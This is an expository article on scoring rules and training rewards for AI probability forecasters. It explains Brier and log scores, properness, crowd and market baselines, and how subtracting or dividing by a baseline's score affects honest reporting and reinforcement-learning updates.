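# Rewarding AI forecasts for beating a crowd or market baseline

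## Forecasts, scores and baselines

A probabilistic forecast states how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. Language models now make such forecasts in large numbers. Once the outcome is known, a formula turns the stated probability into a score. Some scores depend only on the forecast and the outcome, while others measure how much better the forecast did than a baseline, such as even odds, the average human forecaster or the price on a betting market. Researchers use both kinds of score to rank AI forecasters and can also use scores as rewards in training, so it matters what a forecaster has to do to score well.

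Four quantities describe the problem. The report, p, is the probability the forecaster states. The belief, q, is the probability it holds given all its information. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The baseline forecast, b, is the reference probability. Suppose a market puts the rate cut at 60%, and a model given the bank's latest minutes holds a probability of 70% but reports a more cautious 65%. Then b = 0.60, q = 0.70 and p = 0.65. The reward can depend on b, p and y but not on q, which no one else can observe, so it has to favor honest reports even though no one can check whether a report is honest.

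Treating a language model as having a single "belief" is an idealisation, since the same model may answer 65% on one run and 75% on the next. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training forecasting agents, replaces belief with a better-defined quantity, the best forecast anyone could make from the evidence the model has gathered.

### The Brier and log scores

The older of the two standard scores comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would start "playing the system", stating whatever the scoring formula favoured instead of what they expected. His remedy was the squared distance between report and outcome, (p − y)², which forecasters now call the Brier score or Brier loss. Lower is better: 0 for certainty that proves right, 1 for certainty that proves wrong, 0.25 for anyone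 who says 50%. (Brier himself added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2.)

A forecaster with belief q expects the event with probability q, so its expected loss from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability appears only in the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for an honest forecaster. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely receives an average penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.25 for reporting either 90% or 50%.

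*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A score is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's own belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, with higher values better. A forecaster who believes q but reports p lowers their expected log score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is again zero only at p = q. The two scores differ most at the extremes, because the log score has no floor. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

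Many scores that look sensible fail this test. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*, where a forecaster's score is the probability they placed on whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while 5% scores 0.80 and 0% scores highest. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that under the absolute error |p − y|, which looks like a harmless variant of the Brier loss, the best report is 0 for any belief below 50% and 1 for any belief above it.

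In the same post, Kučinskas and colleagues propose a friendlier scale for ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasters: one minus the square root of the average Brier score. They make the easy mistake of calling it strictly proper because the conversion never changes the order of two scores. Preserving order isn't enough to make a score strictly proper. As a reader pointed out in the comments, the new index on a single question is 1 − |p − y|, which again depends only on the absolute error. Over hundreds of independent questions the problem nearly disappears, since no single outcome moves the average much and the square root is nearly straight over such a short range. A training reward computed one question at a time would still have the problem. Relative rewards also modify a proper score, so each of them needs the same check.

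A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities for the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. If 2% of questions resolve the wrong way at random, a forecaster who is certain of an event does best to report 98%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) cites error rates of 1–5% for questions resolved by an automated search system.

### Why raw scores mislead

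Whether an average Brier loss of 0.05 is good depends on the questions. It is poor for events that are 99% certain, because always forecasting 99% would bring the loss down to about 0.01. On questions that look like coin tosses to everyone else, it is excellent, equivalent to putting 78% on the correct outcome every time. This difference comes from the q(1 − q) term, which measures how uncertain a question is and outweighs differences in skill when two forecasters answer different questions.

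It distorts comparisons on a shared set of questions too. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster foresees every rare event perfectly and knows nothing special about the rest; its average loss is about 0.125. Another is clueless about rare events but cuts its loss on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second looks clearly better, though the first did something far more remarkable. (Whether it is also more useful depends on what the forecasts are for. An insurer would want the first.)

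When forecasters choose their own questions, the average Brier score also rewards them for choosing easy ones. Young's *Scoring Rules* lists this as one of the score's flaws, because anyone with a good average has a reason to skip questions that would worsen it. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations.

Ideally, we would subtract the loss that the event's true probability would have earned. The q(1 − q) term would then drop out, leaving only the squared error in the probability. This can't be done for a real election, because it happens only once and its true probability can't be measured. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) do it for simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They pause a city-building or strategy game, have a language model forecast what comes next, and replay the game 1,000 times from the same point with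 different random seeds. The share of replays in which the event occurs serves as the true probability. Outside such simulations, a baseline is used as a substitute for the true probability.

### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question. It needs no data, and one of Metaculus's scores uses it as the starting point. But it is easy to beat when most of the events being forecast are unlikely.

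A historical base rate, which meteorologists call climatology, is usually harder to beat. Brier's paper already included this baseline. It rained on three of his ten sample occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Stating 20% every time, the rate he supposed past records might suggest, would have scored 0.44. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42, but that rate was known only afterwards.

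A claim that a model beats a baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how the baseline was chosen, because the choice can still rely on hindsight. Lee and colleagues selected 940 questions from the city game whose true probability was 5% or less. None of their 24 models beat a constant forecast of 5%, which one could choose only by knowing how the questions were selected. Sixteen beat the base rate from other simulated cities, which doesn't depend on that knowledge. On 983 less lopsided questions from the same game, 23 models beat a constant 50% and 17 beat the base rate. In the strategy game, no model beat either baseline on the comparable set, although the questions there were spread evenly across the probability range, which favors a constant 50%.

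A crowd median reflects what other people know at the time. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three users with equal weight say 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60%, and it would stay at 60% if the third said 1%, so a single extreme forecast can't move it far. Metaculus excludes bots from the median by default, and hides the median when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. The crowd can be small. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people, and subtracts the median's score to adjust for each question's difficulty.

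On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade "Yes" and "No" shares, each worth $1 if that answer proves right. If the highest offer to buy Yes is $0.34 and the lowest offer to sell is $0.40, the site displays the midpoint, 37%. When the gap exceeds ten cents, it displays the last traded price instead, which may be stale. So in a thinly traded market, the displayed probability can differ by several points from any price at which someone could trade. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on Polymarket questions, keeps only those with at least $5,000 of trading. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment, measures how far the agent's log score exceeds that of the market price at the time of each forecast.

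The remaining reference is the average score that other forecasters earned on the same question, rather than the score of a single baseline probability. Metaculus averages its users' log scores, and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) averages AI systems' Brier scores.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program computes a reward for it, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Forecasting suits this method because the outcome of an event provides the correct answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B questions about news events, together with articles from before a cutoff date. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. The reward was the score of that probability, and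 the reasoning was not graded. Because the events had resolved before training, the reward was available immediately. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the same method to events that have not yet happened and gives the negative Brier loss as the reward when they resolve.

A single reward of −0.05 is hard to interpret for the same reason as a raw score of 0.05. Group-relative training addresses this by having the model answer each question several times (eight, in the experiments by Turtel and colleagues) and subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the model answers 60%, 70% and 80%. The 80% answer is reinforced most if the event happens, and the 60% answer is reinforced most if it doesn't. Over many such questions, with the event happening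 70% of the time, the 70% answer averages slightly above the group's mean reward and the other two slightly below it.

The group's average is thus a baseline made from the model's own answers. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting it leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. The standard recipe then divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which can change the probability that training favours. Suppose the model believes an event is 80% likely and its answers cluster closely around that figure. Their Brier rewards vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division cuts the weight of those cases fourfold relative to cases where it happens. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, training then pushes the forecast towards roughly 94%. In their experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly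 changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right. Both they and Turtel and colleagues leave the division out.

The choice of reward makes some difference in practice, even among strictly proper rewards. Properness determines which forecast is best, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite amount of training will produce that forecast. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on five strictly proper rewards. The Brier reward reduced the Brier loss on fresh questions from 0.186 to 0.165. The log reward did almost as well, and its probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely. A reward that concentrates on errors near 50% reduced the loss only to 0.173. Most of the rewards had a single training run, so part of the spread may be due to chance.

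A proper score rewards finding evidence as well as reporting honestly. A forecaster that can say only 50% expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If some research would move its forecast to 80% or 20%, with equal chances, its expected loss falls to 0.16. Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall along similar lines, into evidence it failed to find and evidence it failed to report faithfully.

All of these training runs reward accuracy alone and use an outside baseline, if at all, only to judge the result. Afifi and colleagues also hide the market price during training, because every model they tested drifted towards the price when shown it. A reward for beating the price would seem to discourage this drift. Whether it does depends on which ways of measuring a forecast against a baseline still make p = q the best report. It also depends on whether a model rewarded this way, with b in its prompt,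 learns to find what the crowd has missed or to repeat b.

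## Subtracting the baseline's score

The simplest way to reward a forecaster for beating a baseline is to score the forecast p and the baseline b with the same rule and take the difference. If y is the outcome and S is a score for which higher is better, the reward is S(p, y) − S(b, y). For the Brier loss, where lower is better, the reward is (b − y)² − (p − y)². *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which presents a benchmark that scores AI agents on Polymarket questions, calls this the Alpha Score. Suppose the market's forecast is 60% and an agent's is 80%. If the event happens, the market's loss is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent's reward is 0.12. If it doesn't, the reward is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

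### Why the honest report stays best

A forecaster with belief q expects a reward equal to the expected value of S(p, y) minus the expected value of S(b, y). The report p appears only in the first term, so any report that maximises that term also maximises the expected reward. If S is strictly proper, the only such report is q.

The amount subtracted can vary with the outcome. A market at 60% has a log score of −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it doesn't. The proof requires only that the forecaster's report doesn't affect that amount. This condition fails when a forecast moves the market price used as its baseline. The forecaster may look at the baseline b before reporting. If seeing it changes the forecaster's belief, the best report is the new belief.

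By the same argument, some questions or days can count more than others, as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. Metaculus averages scores over time, so it has to make sure that the weight of each day meets this condition. For example, "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. If the average covered only the days up to resolution, the early days would count much more if a landing came early than if none came. Forecasters would then do best by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. To avoid this, Metaculus averages over the whole planned period and scores any days after an early resolution as zero.

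For the Brier loss, the expected edge has a simple form. The market's expected loss is (q − b)² + q(1 − q) and the forecaster's is (q − p)² + q(1 − q), so the difference is

(q − b)² − (q − p)².

Subtracting the baseline's score removes the term for the question's own uncertainty. With b = 0.60 and q = 0.70, any report between 60% and 80% has a positive expected edge, which peaks at 0.01 for a report of 70%. An honest forecaster always expects an edge of (q − b)², so small disagreements with the baseline are worth very little. A ten-point disagreement is worth 0.01, and a five-point disagreement only 0.0025.

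These are the forecaster's own expectations, which may be wrong. Suppose it forecasts 70% where the market gives 60%, and such events happen 62% of the time. Its average edge is 0.02² − 0.08² = −0.006, even though it was right that the market's probability was too low. Random scatter also lowers the average edge, by an amount equal to its variance. If a language model's answers scatter around the right probability with a standard deviation of five points, it loses 0.0025 per question, which cancels the entire gain from correcting a five-point error in the market's probability.

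With the log score, a forecaster who believes q and reports p against a baseline b has an expected edge of D(q‖b) − D(q‖p). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p) is the expected log score the forecaster loses by reporting p instead of q. A forecaster who believes and reports 70% when the market is at 60% has an expected edge of 0.022.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split the average edge over a set of questions into calibration, meaning how closely probabilities match the frequency of events, and resolution, meaning how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can beat the market on either, but the prices of a busy market are usually close to calibrated already, so most of the available edge has to come from better resolution. Any miscalibration in the forecaster's own probabilities reduces its edge.

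### The Metaculus Baseline score

The Metaculus Baseline score is a log score difference with b fixed at 50%, rescaled so that a perfect forecast earns 100. On a yes-or-no question it is 100(1 + log₂ p) if the answer is Yes and 100(1 + log₂(1 − p)) if it is No. The 1 inside the brackets is the subtraction, because log₂ 0.5 = −1. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely faces these choices:

| Report | Expected score | If the answer is Yes | If the answer is No |
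|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +24 | +48 | −74 |
| 80% | +28 | +68 | −132 |
| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |

The honest report has the best average score, although the 99% report scores highest when the event happens. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

### What the subtraction leaves unchanged

When all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score can't change their ranking. Each forecaster's average edge is the market's average loss minus their own, and the market's average loss is the same for everyone. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where the two rankings matched exactly in every round. The subtraction does make zero meaningful, since an edge of zero means a forecaster did as well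 as the market. In the July 2024 round, every edge was negative because the market price beat all 130 model configurations.

Subtracting the baseline's score can change how forecasters rank when they answer different questions. Suppose one forecaster has an average loss of 0.06 on questions where the market's is 0.05, and another has 0.22 on questions where the market's is 0.24. The first has a much lower raw loss, but the second has the higher edge over the market, at +0.02 against −0.01, and ranking them by edge seems fairer.

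Vaticinus Research notes that a standard correction for difficulty makes the market's score redundant here too. The correction treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Since the market's score depends only on the question, the question effect absorbs it. The paper tests this on 23 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who had answered different sets of questions. Their rankings by raw edge and by raw Brier loss correlated at only 0.36, but after the correction the two methods gave identical results up to rounding error. The paper concludes that benchmarks should never publish the edge as a ranking. That seems too strong for forecasters whose questions don't overlap. Without shared questions, the correction can't separate question difficulty from forecaster skill, and the market may be the only common reference.

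The market's score also cancels in group-relative training, which compares several answers to one question with their average. Take b = 0.60, an event that happens, and a model that answers 60%, 70% and 80%:

| Answer | Brier reward | Brier reward minus group average | Edge over market | Edge minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.063 | 0.00 | −0.063 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.007 | +0.07 | +0.007 |
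| 80% | −0.04 | +0.057 | +0.12 | +0.057 |

The third and fifth columns are the same, and those are the numbers that training uses. If Turtel and colleagues had subtracted a market's score from every valid forecast's reward, each comparison among those forecasts would have stayed the same. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which distorts the probabilities for separate reasons, wouldn't bring the market back in either, since adding a shared amount leaves the spread as it was. So a reward for beating the price, in this form, gives a model no more reason to depart from a price in its prompt than a reward for accuracy does. (The cancellation does require one b for the whole group. It would fail in a live setting where each answer faced the price at its own moment of submission.)

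Some training methods sample only one answer per question, so they have no group average to cancel out the market's score. In these methods, subtracting the score changes the individual updates but not their expected value. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for REINFORCE, the ancestor of current policy-gradient methods. For each sampled answer, REINFORCE adjusts the model's parameters along the direction that makes that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward minus a reference amount. The average update follows the gradient of expected reward as long as the reference amount is independent of the sampled answer, given the input and the current parameters.

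Adding the same reward to every possible answer doesn't change the average training update, because the answers' probabilities sum to one and making one more likely makes others less likely. Suppose a model forecasts 80% with probability θ and 60% otherwise. Per unit of reward, the update to θ is proportional to 1/θ when it forecasts 80% and −1/(1 − θ) when it forecasts 60%. Weighted by how often each forecast occurs, these sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so giving both forecasts the same extra reward adds nothing to the average update.

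The market's score depends on an outcome that the model couldn't see, but subtracting it doesn't bias training because, for a given question, the outcome is independent of which answer the training software sampled. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves more generally that, in tasks where outside events affect the reward, the amount subtracted can depend on information unavailable to the model.

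*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) works out an exception for language models. Training systems often sample answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model, then correct for the mismatch by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Engineers commonly cap these ratios so that a few answers don't dominate. With a cap, the pushes no longer balance, and adding the same amount to every reward changes the direction of training. Subtracting the group's average reward prevents this by removing any shared amount before the weights are applied. The market's score can therefore affect training only when the system doesn't subtract a group average and caps or otherwise alters the ratios.

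### How much noise it removes

An edge is usually easier to measure than a raw loss. Suppose the baseline is b = 0.60 and a forecaster correctly believes the probability is 65% and reports it. Its edge is +0.0375 if the event happens and −0.0625 if it doesn't, with a mean of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.048. Its raw loss is 0.1225 or 0.4225, with a standard deviation of 0.143, so subtracting the baseline's score reduces the variance ninefold.

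Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't always reduce noise. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the standard deviation of the edge is 2|p − b|√(q(1 − q)), where p is the forecaster's report, b is the market's probability and q is the true probability. The standard deviation of the raw loss is |1 − 2p|√(q(1 − q)), so the edge is less noisy only when the report is closer to the market than to 50%. If a forecaster says 55% and the market says 40%, the raw loss is 0.20 or 0.30 and the edge is +0.16 or −0.14, so subtracting makes the variance nine times larger.

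Even where the noise falls, the edge is tiny. In the first example, it takes about 1,460 questions for an edge of 0.0025 to equal two standard errors. With that many questions, about half of forecasters with that edge would still score below two standard errors, because their measured edge is as likely to be below the true one as above it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov require an 80% chance of detecting the edge in a one-sided test at the 5% level, which raises the number of questions to about 2,250.

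Their headline figures are about 350 questions for an edge of 0.02 and 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. Both are based on an agent that typically departs from the market by 15 points, which is pessimistic for the smaller edge. A calibrated forecaster's average edge equals its average squared distance from the market, so an edge of 0.01 implies typical departures of about ten points. An agent that departs by 15 points to earn 0.01 is overreacting to what it knows. The formula behind the headline figures gives about 620 questions for a calibrated forecaster with an edge of 0.01. All these figures are for independent questions, but ten questions about one election contain much less information than ten unrelated ones.

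Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate the difficulty with simulated agents on about 350 questions. Three of the agents based their forecasts on the true probability, with some error, so they had information that the market price didn't reflect. Their average edges were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. An agent that repeats the market price scores exactly zero on every question.

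Less noise makes it easier to tell whether a forecaster beats the market, and can make training more stable when it samples one answer at a time. Subtracting the market's score doesn't help compare two models on the same questions, because that score cancels when their edges are compared, leaving only the difference between their losses.

### The value of skipping a question

If a forecaster may skip questions and a skipped question scores zero, subtracting the baseline's score changes which questions it should attempt. The raw Brier reward, −(p − y)², is never above zero, so a forecaster maximising its total would skip everything. With the score difference, an honest forecaster expects to score (q − b)², which is never negative, and it can guarantee zero by repeating b. Metaculus also scores a forecaster at zero on a question until their first forecast.

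The choice of baseline affects which questions are worth attempting. Under the Metaculus Baseline score, someone who copies a market price of 95% expects about 71 points if the price is right, while someone whose research moves their forecast from 50% to 80% expects about 28. If the same log score used the market as its baseline, the copied forecast would score zero, and the researched one would still expect about 28 points if the market was still at 50%.

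Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an argument over this problem in the points system that Metaculus used as its main score until late 2023. The system was proper, but on many questions it gave points for any forecast, however wrong. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that a proper score can still give bad incentives about whether to forecast and how much effort to spend. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour on one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that a slightly positive average score attracts more forecasts, which makes the site more useful. People forecasting for volume would do best to repeat the crowd's current number, which leaves the crowd forecast unchanged. This is a reasonable defence of the crowd forecast's accuracy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about effort.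 An AI system that could choose its own questions under such a score would earn the most points by copying the crowd on as many questions as possible.

A market baseline removes the reward for copying but creates a selection problem. Suppose a forecaster disagrees with the market by 20 points on one question and by five points on nine others. Answering all ten gives an expected total of 0.0625, or about 0.006 per question. Answering only the first lowers the expected total to 0.04 but raises the average to 0.04. A leaderboard based on averages would therefore reward forecasters for skipping questions on which they had something useful to add. Vaticinus Research warns that when forecasters can choose their questions freely, any measure of contribution beyond the price rewards answering only where the price looks wrong. Sometimes the forecaster has real insight, and sometimes the price is only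 stale because the market is quiet. Requiring everyone to answer the same fixed set of questions avoids the problem.

When the forecaster has to answer a question, subtracting the baseline's score doesn't change the value of research. Suppose the forecaster starts at the market's 60%, and searching would move it to 80% or 40% with equal probability. Searching lowers its expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.20 and raises its expected edge over the market from 0 to 0.04. Both rewards improve by 0.04, so if each search carries a small penalty, the same searches are worth making under either reward.

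### Clipping and other reward terms

Training rewards usually include terms besides the score, and the effect of some of these terms depends on where the score's zero point is. Turtel and colleagues gave any output without a readable probability a fixed penalty of −1 under the Brier reward and −8 under the log reward, at least as bad as the worst valid forecast. If a trainer subtracts the market's score from valid answers but not from this penalty, the market's score no longer fully cancels within a group that contains a failed answer. With a market at 60% and the Brier reward, the gap between a valid answer and a failed one widens by 0.16 if the event happens and by 0.36 if it doesn't. This is mostly harmless, since it only strengthens the push away from failures.

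Giving failed outputs a score of zero, as if the model had abstained, is riskier. A model that loses to the market by 0.03 on average would then score better by failing, and training would reinforce the failures. *Forecast-Dojo* treats an unusable answer as a forecast that gives every option the same probability, so a failure usually scores well below the market. Failures can be common enough for this choice to matter. GPT-OSS-120B failed to produce a usable forecast 19% of the time when it had research tools but no memory of earlier dates.

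Limits on the score difference can do more damage because they can reward overconfidence. Suppose a trainer restricts each difference to between −0.1 and +0.1 so that rare large losses don't dominate. With b = 0.60 and q = 0.65, the honest report still has an expected reward of 0.0025. A report of 100% now earns 0.1 if the event happens and loses only 0.1 if it doesn't, for an expected reward of 0.03, twelve times as much. Any report above about 76% does equally well. A limit on the forecast probability is fairly safe. Turtel and colleagues raise any forecast below 0.1% to that figure before scoring it, so a model with a lower estimate gains nothing by reporting it, but has no reason to distort other forecasts.

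Multiplying the edge by another score can also cause problems. Suppose a trainer gives the written reasoning a quality mark between 0 and 1 and multiplies the forecast's score by it. If that score is 1 − (p − y)², which is never negative, a better mark never lowers the reward. If the trainer multiplies the edge instead, a better mark makes a negative edge more negative, so a model that usually loses to the market can raise its reward by reasoning badly. Adding the mark to the edge avoids this, because a better mark then raises the reward by the same amount whether or not the model beats the market.

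## Dividing by the baseline's loss

An edge of 0.01 is a large improvement on a market whose average loss is 0.02 and a small one on a market whose loss is 0.20. To put such differences on a common scale, weather forecasters often divide by the baseline's loss. The result is the ratio skill score,

1 − loss(p)/loss(b).

Dividing the forecaster's reduction in loss relative to the baseline by the baseline's loss gives a perfect forecast a score of 1, the baseline 0, and a forecaster with three quarters of the baseline's loss 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery explain that atmospheric scientists adopted this ratio because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. They also warn that the ratio is generally improper, even when the underlying loss is proper.

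Murphy (1973) examined this flaw in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, which compares two versions of the score, one computed for each forecast and one computed over a whole collection of forecasts. Scoring each forecast separately can encourage considerable hedging, which means reporting something other than one's belief, while scoring the collection encourages only a little.

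### One question at a time

Suppose the market is at 80%. Its Brier loss is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the forecaster's loss by 25 and about 1.6, respectively. The same loss therefore counts sixteen times as much if the event happens, so the forecaster does best by heavily overstating the event's probability.

This happens even though the forecaster has no influence on b. Unlike subtracting the market's score, dividing by its loss rescales the term containing p, and by an amount that depends on the outcome. A forecaster with belief q wants to minimise the expected ratio of losses,

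q(1 − p)²/(1 − b)² + (1 − q)p²/b².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × [b/(1 − b)]².

In words, the odds of the best report are the odds of the belief times the square of the odds of the baseline. A market at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, so it multiplies the forecaster's odds by 16. The table gives the best report for several beliefs and baselines:

| Belief | Baseline 50% | Baseline 60% | Baseline 80% | Baseline 95% |
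|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 80% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98.5% | 99.93% |

When the market is at 80%, repeating its price gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who believes the event is 20% likely. A forecaster who agrees with the market expects a score of 0 for reporting 80% and 0.69 for reporting 98.5%. A forecaster who believes the event is 50% likely expects −2.32 for reporting 50%, 0 for copying the market and 0.26 for reporting 94%. A model trained on this reward with the price in its prompt could score much higher by reporting a more extreme probability than the price, even if it had no information beyond what the price reflects. Hiding the price wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model could still gain by guessing which side of 50% the market was on and shifting its forecast in that direction.

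The exception is a baseline of 50%, whose loss is 0.25 for either outcome. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay note in *Kairosis* that for yes-or-no questions this is the only baseline that keeps the ratio strictly proper. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the multiplier on the odds becomes ln(1 − b)/ln b, which is about 7 for a market at 80%.

Hassoun and colleagues advise against using ratio skill scores as rewards in forecasting competitions, but they consider them useful for comparing methods afterwards. Their own results suggest the scores may be less useful for this when calculated separately for each question. They tested ways of combining forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, with the crowd's median as the baseline. Always forecasting 50% had an average Brier loss of 0.250, against 0.143 for the median. The skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the two losses, was −0.75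 when calculated from these averages, but −18.7 when calculated for each question and then averaged.

A few questions can produce a gap that large. If the median is 99% and the event happens, the median's loss is 0.0001, and a forecast of 50% has a loss 2,500 times as large. The same effect can reverse a ranking. A simple mean of the forecasts had a slightly lower average loss than a median that gave old forecasts less weight (0.147 against 0.151), but a much worse skill score (−0.66 against −0.21).

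### Averages over many questions

Most published skill scores divide the forecaster's average loss by the baseline's average loss. With many questions, a single outcome changes the divisor only slightly, so the forecaster gains less by exaggerating. Suppose the market gives every question an 80% chance, the forecaster agrees, and the questions are independent. With one question, the forecaster's best report is 98.5%. With ten questions it is about 87%, and with a hundred it is 80.6%. This fits Murphy's finding that such a score is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more forecasts.

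If all hundred questions depend on the same election and resolve together rather than independently, the market's average loss is again either 0.04 or 0.64, and the best report goes back to 98.5%.

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) write in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that skill scores rank forecasters correctly and give them the right incentives. This seems to contradict Gneiting and Raftery, but the definitions differ. Pohle and colleagues divide one expected loss by another, and neither depends on how any particular question turns out. A trainer can't compute a reward from expected losses and has only the average loss on a finite set of questions, which approaches the expected loss as the set grows.

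Small sets also bias the ratio against the forecaster. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters who predict a number, with independent, normally distributed errors. Their true skill relative to each other is zero, but the expected skill score over N predictions is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten predictions and −0.02 for a hundred. The bias arises because a lucky run by the baseline can make the ratio of losses very large, while an unlucky run can only lower it towards zero. Whichever forecaster is the baseline, the other therefore looks worse on average. In Wheatcroft's simulations of yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier and log versions of the ratio were also biased, while plain score differences showed no apparent bias.

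These papers also disagree about whether the ratio is easier to interpret. Pohle and colleagues say its advantage is that a 10% improvement means something to a reader, while a difference of 0.01 doesn't. Wheatcroft objects that the top of the scale is a perfect score, which no one can reach. If events really have an 80% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this has an average loss of 0.16. Against a market with a loss of 0.17, the highest skill score anyone could expect is about 6%, which looks small. The objection seems right for comparisons between sets of questions, which the ratio was introduced to make, because dividing by the baseline's loss doesn't show how much of that loss was avoidable.

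### Choosing the divisor before the outcome

Dividing by a number that doesn't depend on the outcome fixes the ratio. Jolliffe and Stephenson make this point in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* about climatology, the baseline that always forecasts the long-run base rate π. Its average loss is π(1 − π). The skill score is proper if π comes from separate data, because the divisor is then a constant, but it is proper only in the limit of a large sample if π comes from the same outcomes being scored.

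The same repair works for a market price that differs from question to question. The reward becomes

[(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / [b(1 − b)].

The divisor is b(1 − b), the loss the market would have on average if its probability b were right. Copying the market still scores zero, and a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports it expects a reward of (q − b)²/[b(1 − b)]. Honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward because, on any one question, the ordinary score difference is divided by a positive number fixed in advance.

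That number varies a lot between questions, from 4 when the market is at 50% to 6.25 at 80% and 101 at 99%. A forecaster who rightly says 98% when the market is at 99% therefore has about the same expected reward as one who rightly says 55% when the market is at 50%. This may be what a trainer wants, since moving from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of the unlikely outcome. For small disagreements, the rescaled edge is about twice the edge under the log score, so dividing by the baseline's loss makes the Brier score behave more like the log score.

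Dividing by the baseline's loss also makes rewards on near-certain questions very noisy. With the market at 99.9%, a model that says 97% loses about 0.9 if the event happens and gains about 57 if it doesn't. A few wrongly resolved questions could then outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. A trainer can prevent this by setting a minimum divisor of, say, 0.05. Unlike a limit on the reward itself, this keeps the honest report optimal, because the divisor still depends only on b.

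Subtracting the market's score has no effect on group-relative training, but this rescaling does. It multiplies the scores of all answers to a question by the same factor, and subtracting the group's average doesn't remove that factor. For the same gap in Brier loss between answers, a question on which the market is at 99% produces a gradient about 25 times as large as one on which it is at 50%. A model that could learn the right probability for every question would eventually learn the same probabilities with or without the rescaling, but in a finite training run the rescaling affects which errors shrink first.

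Turtel and colleagues compared five proper rewards that differ in how heavily they penalise errors in different parts of the probability range. The model trained with the log reward was better calibrated, but the model trained with the Brier reward was best at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. This is only indirect evidence that weighting questions by a market price matters, because the weights in these rewards depend on the model's own forecast and the experiment didn't test market-price weights.

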